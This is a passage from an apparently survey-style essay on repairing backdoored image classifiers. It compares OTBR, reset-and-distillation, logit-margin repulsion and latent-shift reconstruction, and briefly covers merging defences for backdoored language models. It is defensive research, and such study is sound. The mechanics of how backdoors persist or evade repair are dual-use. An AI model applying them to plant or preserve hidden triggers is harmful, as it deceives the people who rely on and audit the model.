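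Ranking channels with noise also seems less accurate than ranking them with clean images. For Blended and LF, pruning by the noise ranking lowered accuracy more and removed less of the backdoor. Pruning fewer channels would not have closed this gap, because it would have left the backdoor even stronger. For SSBA, some of the lost accuracy may come from pruning more channels than necessary.

A defender with clean images can repair most of this damage. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities* set only the most-changed weights of the selected channels to zero, which left accuracy between 81% and 83%. Fine-tuning on 5% of the clean training data then raised accuracy to about 91%, with attack success below 3%. OTBR has no clean data for fine-tuning, so its second stage has to repair the damage another way.

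### Optimal transport with three channels

Optimal transport is the mathematics of finding the cheapest delivery plan, for example for moving sand from warehouses that hold fixed amounts to building sites that need fixed amounts. The earth mover's distance, which Yan and colleagues used to measure triggers, is the cost of the cheapest plan.

In OTBR, the warehouses are the channels left in one layer of the pruned network, and the sites are all the channels of the same layer in the backdoored network. The cost Cᵢⱼ of moving one unit from channel i to channel j is the squared distance between their weights. The plan Tᵢⱼ states how much goes from i to j, and the algorithm minimises

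Σ Tᵢⱼ · Cᵢⱼ

Every remaining channel supplies the same amount. Each channel in the backdoored network receives an amount proportional to its NWC, so the most suspicious channels receive the most.

In an invented example, a layer has three channels. A has the weights (1, 0, 0), B has (0, 1, 0) and C has (0, 0, 2). The first two inputs carry ordinary features and the third carries the trigger, so C is the backdoor channel. Unlearning gives A and B an NWC of 1 and C an NWC of 2. The defender prunes C, which leaves A and B with a supply of one half each. Moving a unit from A to A or from B to B costs nothing, moving it between A and B costs 2, and moving it from either one to C costs 5. The cheapest plan is:

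| | To A (needs ¼) | To B (needs ¼) | To C (needs ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A (has ½) | ¼ | 0 | ¼ |
| From B (has ½) | 0 | ¼ | ¼ |

The algorithm then builds an aligned version of the pruned layer. Each channel's new weights are a weighted average of the weights of the channels that supply it, in the plan's proportions. A and B keep their old weights, and C becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0), a mixture of A and B that does not respond to the trigger. The next layer is aligned to match, so its weight on C becomes the average of its weights on A and B.

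Finally, the algorithm averages the aligned network with the backdoored one:

repaired weights = λ · aligned weights + (1 − λ) · backdoored weights

The mixing weight λ is 0.5 by default. In the example, C ends up as (0.25, 0.25, 1).

### Why restoring half of the backdoored network need not restore the backdoor

The repaired channel C still responds to the trigger, but half as strongly as before. Whether the attack works depends on how the next layer processes that response.

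Suppose the next layer has one channel, which raises the target class's score and has weights of 0 on A and B and 3 on C. In the backdoored network, a trigger of strength 1 makes C output 2, which adds 6 to the target score. The aligned network has a weight of 0 on C, so averaging the two networks gives a weight of 1.5. In the averaged network, the same trigger makes C output 1, which adds 1.5 to the target score. If the true class was ahead by 2, the attack fails.

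Plain averaging skips the alignment. The pruned network differs from the original only in the channels set to zero, so averaging the two with λ at 0.5 just halves those channels. C outputs 1, but the next layer's weight on it is still 3, so the target score rises by 3 and the attack succeeds. Aligned averaging weakens both the channel and its connection to the target class.

Lin and colleagues compared the two kinds of averaging on the four CIFAR-10 networks in the earlier table:

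| Attack | Plain averaging | Aligned averaging |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.30% / 81.13% | 90.11% / 1.08% |
| Blended | 92.06% / 16.76% | 92.01% / 1.64% |
| LF | 90.97% / 60.40% | 87.68% / 9.69% |
| SSBA | 89.84% / 40.57% | 85.27% / 9.54% |
| Mean | 91.04% / 49.72% | 88.77% / 5.49% |

Plain averaging recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy but left the backdoors working about half the time. Alignment reduced attack success much further. It lowered accuracy very little for BadNets and Blended, but by 3.29 points for LF and 4.57 points for SSBA. The ablation does not vary λ. Plain averaging might remove more of the backdoor if the pruned network had a larger share, although accuracy would probably fall too.

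The repair also depends on how the algorithm divides the supply. When Lin and colleagues gave the backdoored network's channels equal or random shares instead of shares proportional to their NWC, the repair no longer worked consistently across six attacks. Alignment therefore seems to help only when it sends the ordinary weights to the suspicious channels.

### Results on three datasets

The main tests use PreAct-ResNet18 with 10% of the training images poisoned. The last column gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

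| Dataset and attack | Before repair | After OTBR | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 91.32% / 95.03% | 90.11% / 1.08% | 1.21 |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 93.47% / 99.92% | 92.01% / 1.64% | 1.46 |
| CIFAR-10, Input-aware | 90.67% / 98.26% | 86.52% / 0.37% | 4.15 |
| CIFAR-10, LF | 93.19% / 99.28% | 87.68% / 9.69% | 5.51 |
| CIFAR-10, SSBA | 92.88% / 97.86% | 85.27% / 9.54% | 7.61 |
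| CIFAR-10, Trojan | 93.42% / 100.00% | 90.62% / 7.50% | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 91.25% / 89.73% | 88.12% / 10.93% | 3.13 |
| Tiny ImageNet, BadNets | 56.23% / 100.00% | 54.13% / 0.00% | 2.10 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Input-aware | 57.45% / 98.85% | 51.40% / 0.02% | 6.05 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SSBA | 55.22% / 97.71% | 54.15% / 3.89% | 1.07 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Trojan | 55.89% / 99.98% | 53.85% / 0.14% | 2.04 |
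| Tiny ImageNet, WaNet | 56.78% / 99.49% | 55.64% / 0.03% | 1.14 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | 67.22% / 87.43% | 66.81% / 0.00% | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-100, Input-aware | 65.24% / 98.61% | 59.64% / 4.21% | 5.60 |
| CIFAR-100, SSBA | 69.06% / 97.22% | 66.89% / 1.28% | 2.17 |
| CIFAR-100, WaNet | 64.04% / 97.72% | 62.91% / 8.18% | 1.13 |

OTBR met the lenient rule for success in all 16 tests, while CLP met it in only two. On average, OTBR lowered attack success by 93.66 points and accuracy by 2.97. NAD and ANP, which used 5% of the clean training data, lost less accuracy (2.64 and 2.55 points) but removed less of the backdoor.

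Under a stricter rule, where a repair must leave attack success below 5% and reduce accuracy by less than 5 points, OTBR would succeed in 9 of the 16 tests. It would fail on four of the seven CIFAR-10 networks, including three whose triggers alter the whole picture (LF, SSBA and WaNet). The SSBA network lost the most accuracy.

The Input-aware and WaNet rows are harder to interpret because these networks were less accurate than they should have been before the repair. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) found that BackdoorBench trains both at a constant learning rate, because the first planned reduction comes only when training ends. Correcting the schedule for a nearly clean network trained with the WaNet recipe raised its accuracy from 91.50% to 94.18%. Fine-tuning on clean images can recover the accuracy lost to poor training, but OTBR cannot. On the CIFAR-10 network with the Input-aware backdoor,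 OTBR lowered accuracy by 4.15 points but finished 6.66 points below NAD, because NAD raised accuracy.

Xu and colleagues also recommend running each repair on a network without a backdoor, to measure how much accuracy is lost to the repair itself. They did not test OTBR, but one of Lin and colleagues' additional experiments is close to such a test. With only 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, the BadNets backdoor did not take hold, as shown by an attack success rate of 1.23% before the repair. OTBR still lowered accuracy from 93.61% to 90.83%. An owner who repairs a harmless network as a precaution can expect to lose roughly this much accuracy.

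Accuracy varied more in these additional experiments than in the main ones. On Tiny ImageNet with 1% of the images poisoned, accuracy fell from 57.15% to 48.29%, close to the 10-point limit. On an ordinary ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, OTBR lowered accuracy by 7.08 points and left attack success at 8.07%, while CLP removed nearly as much of the backdoor and lost almost no accuracy. On VGG-19, OTBR reduced attack success to 0.11% for the Trojan backdoor but only to 18.37% for the LF backdoor, just inside the limit for attack success.

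These figures are averages over all classes and may hide larger losses in some of them. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that D3, the repair that moves weights away from their original values, raised a CIFAR-100 network's overall accuracy by 0.72 points, but the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points. Lin and colleagues do not report accuracy by class, so OTBR might have the same problem.

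### Choosing the pruning share and mixing weight

An owner has to set the number of unlearning steps, the share of channels to prune and λ without seeing any scores. Lin and colleagues varied these settings on one CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor.

| Setting | Default | Range that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Share of channels pruned, with 20 unlearning steps | 5% | 5% to 25% |
| Mixing weight λ | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
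| Largest label given to the noise, counting from 0 | 9 | 4 to 9 |

The ranges are wide, but the default pruning share is at the bottom of its range and the default λ is near the bottom of its own. An owner worried that a backdoor will be hard to remove might therefore raise both. Raising λ gives the aligned network more influence, which removes more of the backdoor but also lowers accuracy. Pruning a larger share tends to require more unlearning steps.

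The BadNets result is a poor guide to how many channels an owner can safely prune. Before averaging, pruning 5% of the channels lowered the BadNets network's accuracy by 6 points and the SSBA network's by 52. Pruning 25% might be harmless to the BadNets network and ruin the SSBA one, and the owner does not know which kind of backdoor the network has.

The best argument for the defaults is that Lin and colleagues describe one set of values for all three datasets, without adjusting it to each attack. However, they do not explain how they chose those values, and they could measure attack success while developing the method. The defaults are therefore reasonable for networks like those in the paper, but the owner of a different network cannot tell whether they are suitable.

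### Merging models in other repairs

Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, proposed merging backdoored language models with other models to remove the backdoor, about six months before OTBR appeared. Lin and colleagues' description of OTBR as the first use of optimal transport and model fusion in backdoor defence is therefore too broad for model fusion. *Cut the Deadwood Out* (2025) describes a more selective form of merging for language models, which replaces chosen modules of the backdoored model with those of a single second model. Neither method requires retraining.

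These methods need a second model, which the owner of a specialised image classifier may not have. OTBR avoids this by pruning the original network to make the second. The disadvantage is that the pruned network has no new abilities, so any ability to classify clean images that pruning destroys can be recovered only from the backdoored network.

Merging can also create a security problem. *From Parameters to Feature Space* describes merged models as highly susceptible to backdoor attacks, and reports that defences which edit the weights directly often cannot remove the backdoor without greatly reducing accuracy. An owner who downloads a second network to merge with the first therefore has to trust the second network too.

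### OTBR on ImageNet and vision transformers

OTBR's developers tested it only on pictures of at most 64 by 64 pixels. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues tested it on ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and much larger pictures. They were studying a new attack, but they also ran every defence in their study, including OTBR, on four standard backdoors. One of these, Refool, uses a trigger that looks like a reflection in glass. Fine-pruning used 1% of the training images, and the other two repairs used none.

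| Attack | Before repair | OTBR | CLP | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 76.46% / 99.11% | 60.5% / 99.3% | 74.2% / 0.0% | 70.2% / 0.0% |
| Blended | 75.98% / 99.89% | 71.6% / 99.1% | 66.5% / 87.9% | 71.1% / 99.5% |
| Refool | 75.65% / 97.73% | 54.3% / 98.4% | 67.8% / 87.2% | 69.9% / 48.5% |
| WaNet | 76.19% / 99.98% | 69.4% / 90.8% | 77.3% / 13.7% | 71.3% / 0.0% |

OTBR failed on all four networks. Fine-pruning completely removed the BadNets and WaNet backdoors, so these two were not unusually persistent. CLP also did much better than OTBR on them, but Lee and colleagues tried a range of thresholds for CLP and reported the best result, which an owner could not do.

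The BadNets result suggests that the noise ranking itself failed. Accuracy fell by about 16 points while the trigger worked as well as before, so the repair damaged channels needed to classify ordinary pictures and missed the ones the backdoor uses. Pruning a larger share in the same order would probably have reduced accuracy even further.

Several differences could explain this. The network is deeper and has far more classes than those in the original tests. Lin and colleagues also used noise of 32 by 32 pixels, which may activate a network trained on large photographs very differently from one trained on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues state that they used the best configuration of each method, but they do not give OTBR's pruning share, mixing weight or noise size, so it is unclear whether better settings would have helped.

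The accuracy figures may not be exactly comparable either. CLP appears to raise the WaNet network's accuracy by about a point, which is unusual for pruning without training, so the researchers may have measured accuracy differently before and after the repairs. Such a difference would not explain attack success rates above 90%.

More outside tests of OTBR would help, but even recent comparisons omit it. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with eight data-free defences, including CLP and *Clean and Compact*, but not OTBR.

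It is also unclear how OTBR would work on vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and process them largely without convolutional channels. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) describes an attempt to extend a different pruning defence to a transformer trained on traffic signs. The researchers pruned individual dimensions of the lists of numbers that represent each patch, and left open whether pruning other parts would work better. Anyone adapting OTBR would also have to choose which parts to prune before ranking them, and would then need a way to align the parts that remain.

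## Repair with unlabelled images or very few clean ones

OTBR works without any images from the network's task, but many owners could collect some. A hospital that uses a diagnostic network has its own scans, even if it cannot see the training scans, and the buyer of a traffic sign classifier can photograph signs. On CIFAR-10, repair with 2,500 unlabelled task images removed most of a backdoor and lowered accuracy by about one point. With labels, 500 images or fewer gave similar results. Unrelated photographs worked against only some triggers.

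### Resetting some weights and distilling on unlabelled images

In *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022) distil the backdoored network (the teacher) into a student of the same design, using real, unlabelled images without the trigger. The defender first copies the teacher to make the student, then replaces a randomly chosen share of the student's weights with random numbers. An exact copy would already match the teacher on every image, so distillation would not change it, while a completely random student would need far more images to become accurate.

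The defender replaces a larger share of the weights in deeper blocks of layers. In a ResNet-18, which has eight blocks, the share is 1% in the first convolutional layer and the first two blocks, 3% in the next two blocks, 9% in the two after that, and 27% in the last two. In the final layer it is 10%. The last blocks hold most of the weights, so the defender replaces about a fifth of the whole network. In a last-block channel with 4,608 weights, the defender replaces about 1,240.

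The reset damages both the backdoor and the ordinary features. The student then trains for 100 passes over the images to match the teacher's probabilities. This restores the features needed to classify clean images, but provides little signal for relearning the response to the trigger.

Pang and colleagues reset fewer weights in the early layers because those layers detect simple features that every class needs. When they instead reset more weights in the early layers than in the later ones, mean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.59% to 86.30%. But resetting the same share in every layer gave 91.39% and almost the same attack success rate. The exact schedule therefore matters little as long as the early layers keep most of their weights, which helps an owner who cannot tune it.

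### Results with images from the task

The table gives mean clean accuracy, then mean attack success rate, over six attacks. Pang and colleagues trained 14 networks for each attack. Every repair except the one in the last row used 2,500 images.

| Repair | Labels | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs (GTSRB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 92.74% / 97.18% | 97.91% / 97.48% |
| Fine-tuning | yes | 91.98% / 21.31% | 99.81% / 54.87% |
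| NAD | yes | 91.82% / 11.26% | 99.83% / 31.83% |
| ANP | yes | 90.14% / 1.56% | 95.84% / 16.29% |
| i-BAU | yes | 91.19% / 10.47% | 99.75% / 5.27% |
| Reset and distillation | no | 91.59% / 3.74% | 97.05% / 0.54% |
| Reset and distillation, 5,000 images | no | 92.11% / 4.87% | 98.16% / 1.26% |

The method removed more of the backdoors without labels than most of the repairs that used labels. The benefit of labels is clearest in the accuracy on traffic signs. Fine-tuning, NAD and i-BAU reduced the share of misclassified signs from about 2% to about 0.2%, because labels can correct the original network's mistakes, while a student that only copies the teacher mostly inherits those mistakes.

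These conditions were favourable, because the repair images came from the same official test sets as the images used for scoring. An owner's pictures would probably resemble the training data less.

The method also did worse when the attacker had poisoned more of the training set. With a BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate after repair was 3.0% when 10% of the training images were poisoned, but 19.3% when 20% were. NAD reduced it to 1.6% at 20%. Pang and colleagues suggest that heavy poisoning biases the teacher towards the target class even on clean images, and that the student inherits this bias.

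On larger images from ten ImageNet classes, with 300 images per class held out from training, the method reduced mean attack success across four attacks from 97.6% to 2.4%. Mean accuracy rose from 78.1% to 78.9%.

### Results with unrelated images

Pang and colleagues also repaired the CIFAR-10 networks with images from other datasets. They used 2,500 images of traffic signs, 2,500 photographs from Tiny ImageNet, and a more varied set of 20,000 photographs, 20 from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The table gives the attack success rate after each repair, with mean accuracy in the last row.

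| Attack | CIFAR-10 images | Traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet | Varied ImageNet set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.00% | 11.30% | 4.47% | 3.03% |
| Blended | 4.90% | 6.68% | 61.75% | 11.87% |
| Input-aware | 1.96% | 1.62% | 1.52% | 1.52% |
| Clean-label | 1.81% | 3.49% | 1.95% | 1.46% |
| SIG | 0.91% | 0.98% | 14.58% | 17.79% |
| WaNet | 9.86% | 83.89% | 7.62% | 22.60% |
| Mean attack success | 3.74% | 17.99% | 15.32% | 9.71% |
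| Mean accuracy | 91.59% | 82.59% | 91.06% | 91.99% |

The two sets of photographs preserved accuracy about as well as CIFAR-10 images did. However, they are somewhat related to the task, because ImageNet, like CIFAR-10, contains many dogs, birds, ships and trucks. Traffic signs are a better test of unrelated pictures, and using them reduced accuracy by about ten points. Repairing a network that reads medical scans with everyday photographs is probably closer to the traffic-sign case.

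Each collection also failed against a different trigger. The Blended backdoor still worked on 62% of images after repair with Tiny ImageNet, and WaNet still worked on 84% after repair with traffic signs. So an owner who does not know the trigger cannot tell which collection to avoid.

Collecting more unrelated photographs does not reliably help. As Pang and colleagues increased the number from 500 to 5,000, attack success rose for Blended, SIG and WaNet. They suggest that some internet pictures contain faint noise that resembles these triggers. This fits Hong and colleagues' explanation for backdoors that pass through patches of a single picture. Longer training may also contribute, because 100 passes over 5,000 images give the student ten times as many training steps as 100 passes over 500.

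Using more varied photographs seemed to help. When the total stayed at 2,000, attack success tended to fall as the number of classes rose, while accuracy hardly changed.

Pang and colleagues also tested whether a student learns less of the backdoor if it is given only the teacher's top class for each image. With Tiny ImageNet photographs, withholding the probabilities did not help. The mean attack success rate was 16.53%, compared with 15.32% for the full probabilities, and accuracy fell by a further 2.29 points. The student had kept about four fifths of the teacher's weights, though, so the result may not apply to students trained from scratch.

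*Rethinking the Necessity of Labels in Backdoor Removal* uses unlabelled task images to repair a pre-trained backbone, the part of a network that extracts features for a later classifier. The method searches for small changes to images that shift their features as a trigger would, then trains the backbone to resist them.

*REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) leaves the network's weights unchanged. It trains a second network to transform every incoming picture and reassigns the meanings of the outputs, so that the output for "cat" might now stand for "ship". The reassignment allows the transformation to alter pictures heavily, which disrupts triggers. But the backdoor remains in the original network, so the method protects the owner only while the added parts stay in place.

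### Logit-Margin Repulsion

If the clean images have labels, a repair can push the network directly away from the target class. Yang, Xu and colleagues do this in two stages in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026), after searching for the target class. For the search, the defender copies the network and trains the copy to unlearn a small batch of clean images until its accuracy is close to chance. The suspect is the class to which the copy then gives the highest average log-probability.

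This search identified the target class correctly in every reported test, on five combinations of network and dataset, but all of the networks had a backdoor. Because the rule always picks a class, an owner who repaired a clean network as a precaution would suppress a harmless class.

The first stage works on the network's scores for each class, called logits. For a suspected target class c, it minimises

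classification error + α · max(0, z_c − z_other + m₁) + β · max(0, z_rival − z_true + m₂)

The classification error and the second term both leave out images that belong to class c. In the second term, z_c is the score of class c and z_other is the highest score among the other classes. In the third, z_true is the score of the correct class and z_rival is the highest score among the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues set m₁ to 3, m₂ to 0.5, α to 1 and β to 0.25.

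Suppose a picture of a cat scores 8 for cat and 6 for frog, the target class. The second term is 6 − 8 + 3 = 1, so training lowers the frog score or raises the cat score until the cat score is at least 3 higher. A trigger that adds 2.5 to the frog score would have changed the answer to frog before training but not afterwards.

The supplement to *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) proves that a trigger must fail if the margin exceeds the largest gain the trigger can produce. A margin of 3 does not guarantee this, because clean images in the backdoored network tested there typically already had a margin of 6 to 8, and the trigger overcame it. The supplement's measurements show that the first stage also shrank the trigger's effect on the features entering the final layer. This probably matters more than the margin.

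In the second stage, the defender compares the target class's final-layer weights before and after the first stage, and prunes the inputs whose weights changed most. Fine-tuning on all the clean images then teaches the network to recognise the target class again. The pruned inputs stay at zero, so the backdoor cannot return through them.

On CIFAR-10, the full method reduced mean attack success over nine attacks from 96.80% to 0.53%, while mean accuracy fell from 95.55% to 95.03%. With the same images, attack success was still 23.15% after NAD and 15.94% after i-BAU. On a ResNet-34 with 12 ImageNet classes, the new method reduced attack success from 94.18% to 0.68% and accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point.

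The method also worked on a vision transformer with 12 ImageNet classes. After the repair, attack success was below 1% for all four triggers tested, and accuracy fell by 0.33 to 3 points. For the Blended trigger, however, the repaired transformer assigned only 67.58% of triggered images to their true class, although it rarely assigned the rest to the attacker's target class.

These results warrant caution. Yang and colleagues trained accurate clean networks before adding the backdoors, which may make the backdoors easier to remove than those a network learns from the start. The supplement's results for Blended are also identical on VGG-16 and MobileNetV2, down to the last digit, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

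### How few labelled images are enough

Yang and colleagues state that 0.1% of the clean data is enough, which would be 50 images for CIFAR-10. Their main tests used 1%, which they describe both as 1% of the training set and as 1% of the test set, so they could have used 500 or 100 CIFAR-10 images. A timing test used 500 images and took 22 seconds on one GPU.

The evidence for smaller sets comes from ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with two backdoors, BadNets and LIRA. LIRA learns an almost invisible trigger. Ten images were enough to reduce attack success to about 0.5%, and accuracy improved as the set grew. There is no separate result for a vision transformer with 0.1% of the data.

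If the defender picks ten images at random from ten equally common classes, there is a 35% chance that none belongs to the target class. The second stage would then have no examples from which to relearn that class. Fifty images reduce the chance to about 0.5%, but if the network has 200 classes, most of them would still have no examples.

### Conditional backdoors

A conditional backdoor stays inactive until the owner compresses the network. Before then, the trigger does nothing, so even a tester who knows it would find no backdoor in the network as delivered. Quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer bits, activates one kind. Pruning, which many developers use to make networks smaller, activates another.

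Yang and colleagues repaired such networks before compressing them. On ResNet-18, their method reduced attack success after 8-bit quantization from 99.73% to 0.47% and lowered accuracy by half a point. For a variant trained by distillation, it reduced attack success from 99.58% to 0.14% but lowered accuracy by nearly two points. Two defences designed for quantization backdoors removed both backdoors almost as well but left most ordinary backdoors working.

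Pruning backdoors were harder to remove. The tests used about 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for the repair and another 10% of the training data to guide the later pruning. The table gives the network's accuracy before pruning and the attack success rate after the owner prunes the repaired network.

| Network | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair | Attack success, 50% pruned | Attack success, 60% pruned |
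|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90.93% | 84.65% | 1.54% | 1.91% |
| VGG-16 | 87.73% | 80.29% | 5.02% | 12.93% |
| MobileNetV2 | 90.87% | 86.50% | 2.14% | 2.91% |

Without the repair, the backdoor worked at least 99.8% of the time at both levels of pruning. The repair is therefore useful, but it lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points and needed about 6,000 images in total, far more than the 0.1% stated in the abstract.

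### Reconstructing the changes a trigger causes

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, November 2025) also works just before the final layer, where the network has reduced each picture to a list of numbers called features. A trigger succeeds by shifting these features, and the researchers estimate the shift from clean images instead of searching for the trigger's pixels.

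For each class k, they compute the shortest shift s that sends every clean image to that class:

minimise ½ · ‖s‖²  such that  (w_k − w_j) · (x̂ + s) ≥ 0

The condition must hold for every image and every other class j. Here x̂ is an image's list of features, and w_k and w_j are the final layer's weights for classes k and j. Suppose a classifier has two features and two classes, with the cat score equal to the first feature and the frog score equal to the second. An image with features (5, 1) is classified as a cat. The shortest shift that brings it to the boundary with frog is (−2, 2), which makes both scores 3.

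For each pair of classes, only the image furthest from the boundary matters, so a ten-class network has nine conditions per target. A standard solver finds the exact solution. A solution provably exists if the final layer's weight differences are independent of one another and there are at least as many features as classes. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so this guarantee would not cover one with 1,000 classes.

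Training with a backdoor tends to bring the target class's boundary closer to the other classes, so the target class's shift should be unusually short. Iwahana and colleagues flag a class if its shift is shorter than the mean by a set number of standard deviations. They used 2 for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs and 3.5 for Tiny ImageNet, and identified the target class for all six attacks on each dataset.

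The limit has to suit the number of classes. None of ten shift lengths can be more than 3 standard deviations from their mean, so a limit of 3.5 would never flag anything on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, a limit of 2 would have flagged a class in a clean network, where the shortest shift was 2.45 standard deviations below the mean.

The repair then fine-tunes the network to classify each image correctly both with and without the target class's shift. A weight β sets how much the shifted images count. This fine-tuning requires labels, although finding the shift does not.

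One shift can stand in for many triggers, because triggers that look different from picture to picture may still cause a similar change near the output. With 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, the method left attack success rates of 0.52% for WaNet and 0.38% for the Input-aware attack. It did worst on BadNets, at 10.88%.

The table gives the mean results for three amounts of labelled data.

| Share of training data | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet |
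|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 93.73% / 99.71% | 94.23% / 98.95% | 62.16% / 99.82% |
| 1% | 90.64% / 0.96% | 70.17% / 0.00% | 56.73% / 0.01% |
| 5% | 92.24% / 2.43% | 93.94% / 2.39% | 58.88% / 0.41% |
| 10% | 92.55% / 2.95% | 94.34% / 1.66% | 55.08% / 0.04% |

One percent of the data was enough to remove the backdoors but not always enough to preserve accuracy. Iwahana and colleagues attribute the 24-point loss on traffic signs to the dataset's complexity. However, accuracy fell much less on Tiny ImageNet, which has more than four times as many classes. A more likely cause is β, which was 2.0 for traffic signs and 0.1 for Tiny ImageNet. The researchers chose these values by comparing accuracy and attack success, which an owner could not do.

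The same paper retested CLP, which uses no images. On CIFAR-10, CLP left a mean accuracy of 75.73% and an attack success rate of 29.33%. Much of the accuracy loss came from the WaNet network, whose accuracy fell to 10.23%, about the level of guessing. Under the same conditions, using 500 labelled images gave about 15 points more accuracy and removed the backdoors nearly completely. Other methods can also use extra images. FT-SAM, an improved form of fine-tuning, did slightly better on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 images, at 92.86% accuracy and 2.02% attack success, although its attack success rate on traffic signs was still 34.09%.

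### Which images an owner could collect

Unlabelled images from the network's task activate the features it needs, so a repair can preserve those features and let others weaken. With labels, the repair can also correct the original network's errors, and the owner can measure accuracy. Unrelated images provide only variety, and the teacher network's outputs on them may be meaningless or influenced by the backdoor.

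| Images | Number used on CIFAR-10 | Who could plausibly collect them |
|---|---|---|
| From the task, without labels | 2,500 | A hospital with its own scans, or a buyer who can photograph the subject |
| From the task, with labels | 10 to 5,000 | The same owners, if someone can label the images correctly |
| Unrelated | 2,500 to 20,000 | Almost anyone |

A hospital could probably gather 2,500 unlabelled scans from its archive, if data protection rules allow it. Labelling 500 of them at two minutes each would take a radiologist about 17 hours. Rare diagnoses are a harder problem. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of images in every class, but if one patient in a hundred has a certain disease, 500 random scans would contain only about five examples of it, so the hospital would need to select scans by diagnosis.

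In the reconstruction tests, the 1% set for a traffic sign network is about 390 photographs, or nine per class, which was too few to preserve accuracy. The 5% set is nearly 2,000, which a buyer working alone could photograph and label in a few weeks. Someone who downloads a network that recognises thousands of strangers' faces could not collect a similar set, and neither could a software firm without access to hospital scans. They would have to rely on public images of the same kind, if any exist, or on unrelated ones.

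## What a defender must assume when there is no data

An owner who cannot collect suitable images has only the network's weights. The weights determine how the network responds to every image, but not whether the response is correct. To decide which responses to remove, the owner must assume something about the trigger or the task.

### Two countries with the same traffic sign network

In a hypothetical country, road crews reuse old signs by sticking a small yellow square on them, and by law any sign with the square counts as a speed limit sign. A training set from that country includes stop signs with yellow squares, correctly labelled as speed limits. In a second country the square means nothing, but an attacker has added it to pictures of stop signs and labelled them as speed limits, as in BadNets. The two training sets could be identical, and the same training program, started with the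 same random numbers, would then produce the same weights.

The correct label for a stop sign with a yellow square is "speed limit" in the first country and "stop" in the second. A repair that uses only the weights has the same input in both cases, so it returns the same network, which must be wrong in one of the countries. If it removes the rule that labels these signs "speed limit", and 3% of the first country's signs carry a square, accuracy there falls by up to 3 points. If it keeps the rule, the backdoor still works in the second country. Choosing at random does not help, because a repair that removes the rule with probability p is wrong with probability p in the first country and 1 − p in the second, which averages one half for any p.

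More computing power would not help either, because the missing fact is not in the weights. Clean images would supply it. About 15 of 500 random pictures of signs from the first country would have a square, while none from the second country would.

The argument shows that no data-free repair can be right for every conceivable task, but plausible assumptions may still hold in practice. Most owners know that a small sticker doesn't change the meaning of a road sign, so they can rule out the first country. Existing repairs rely on assumptions about backdoors instead. CLP assumes that a few unusually sensitive channels carry the backdoor, DHBE assumes that the trigger is a small patch, and OTBR assumes that unlearning noise changes the backdoor's channels most. Only experiments can show how often these assumptions hold.

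### Natural features that act as triggers

Real datasets contain less contrived versions of the yellow square. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature. They pasted computer-generated hats on cat pictures in the ImageNet training set and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the network more likely to predict "cat". An attacker may not need to change the training data at all. Inserting a tennis ball into a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to predict "deer".

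Natural triggers also make detection harder. *EX-RAY* (2021) reports that in one round of TrojAI, a competition to find backdoored networks, up to 40% of the 552 clean networks had natural features hard to distinguish from planted backdoors, so competitors raised many false alarms. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) points out that almost all defences are evaluated only on backdoored networks, so published tests may not reveal these false alarms.

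A false alarm matters for repair only if it lowers accuracy, and Neural Cleanse's false alarms lower it only slightly. Removing a natural trigger may even be desirable, since an attacker can exploit it too.

### From a poisoned training set to a finished network

Khaddaj and colleagues study a defender who has the poisoned training set and wants to find the altered examples. They propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the set. Let g(k) be the average score that networks give to the labelled class of examples with a certain feature, when k other examples with that feature were in the training data. The strength of the feature is

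g(k + 1) − g(k)

A feature's strength is the effect of adding one more training example that contains it. One argument for assuming that the planted trigger is the strongest feature is that any stronger feature would make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to flag the planted one first.

To estimate these strengths, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks for each of eight attack settings on CIFAR-10, usually on random halves of the training set. After they removed the most suspicious examples, a newly trained network classified 83% to 85% of triggered images correctly in every setting, compared with 11% to 76% without the defence. In one setting, the assumption failed at first. Half of the training set already contained so many triggered images that adding more had no effect, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the set fixed this, but the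 researchers identified the problem by looking at the trigger's strength, which a real defender could not do.

An owner who has only the finished network cannot use this method, because it requires retraining on parts of the original data. But that owner still faces the same difficulty. Anyone with the training set can train the network, and so knows at least as much as someone with only the weights. If the training set isn't enough to tell whether hats are a trigger, the weights of a network trained on it aren't either. This reasoning applies to backdoors planted through the data, but an attacker who edits the weights directly might leave traces that ordinary training would not produce.

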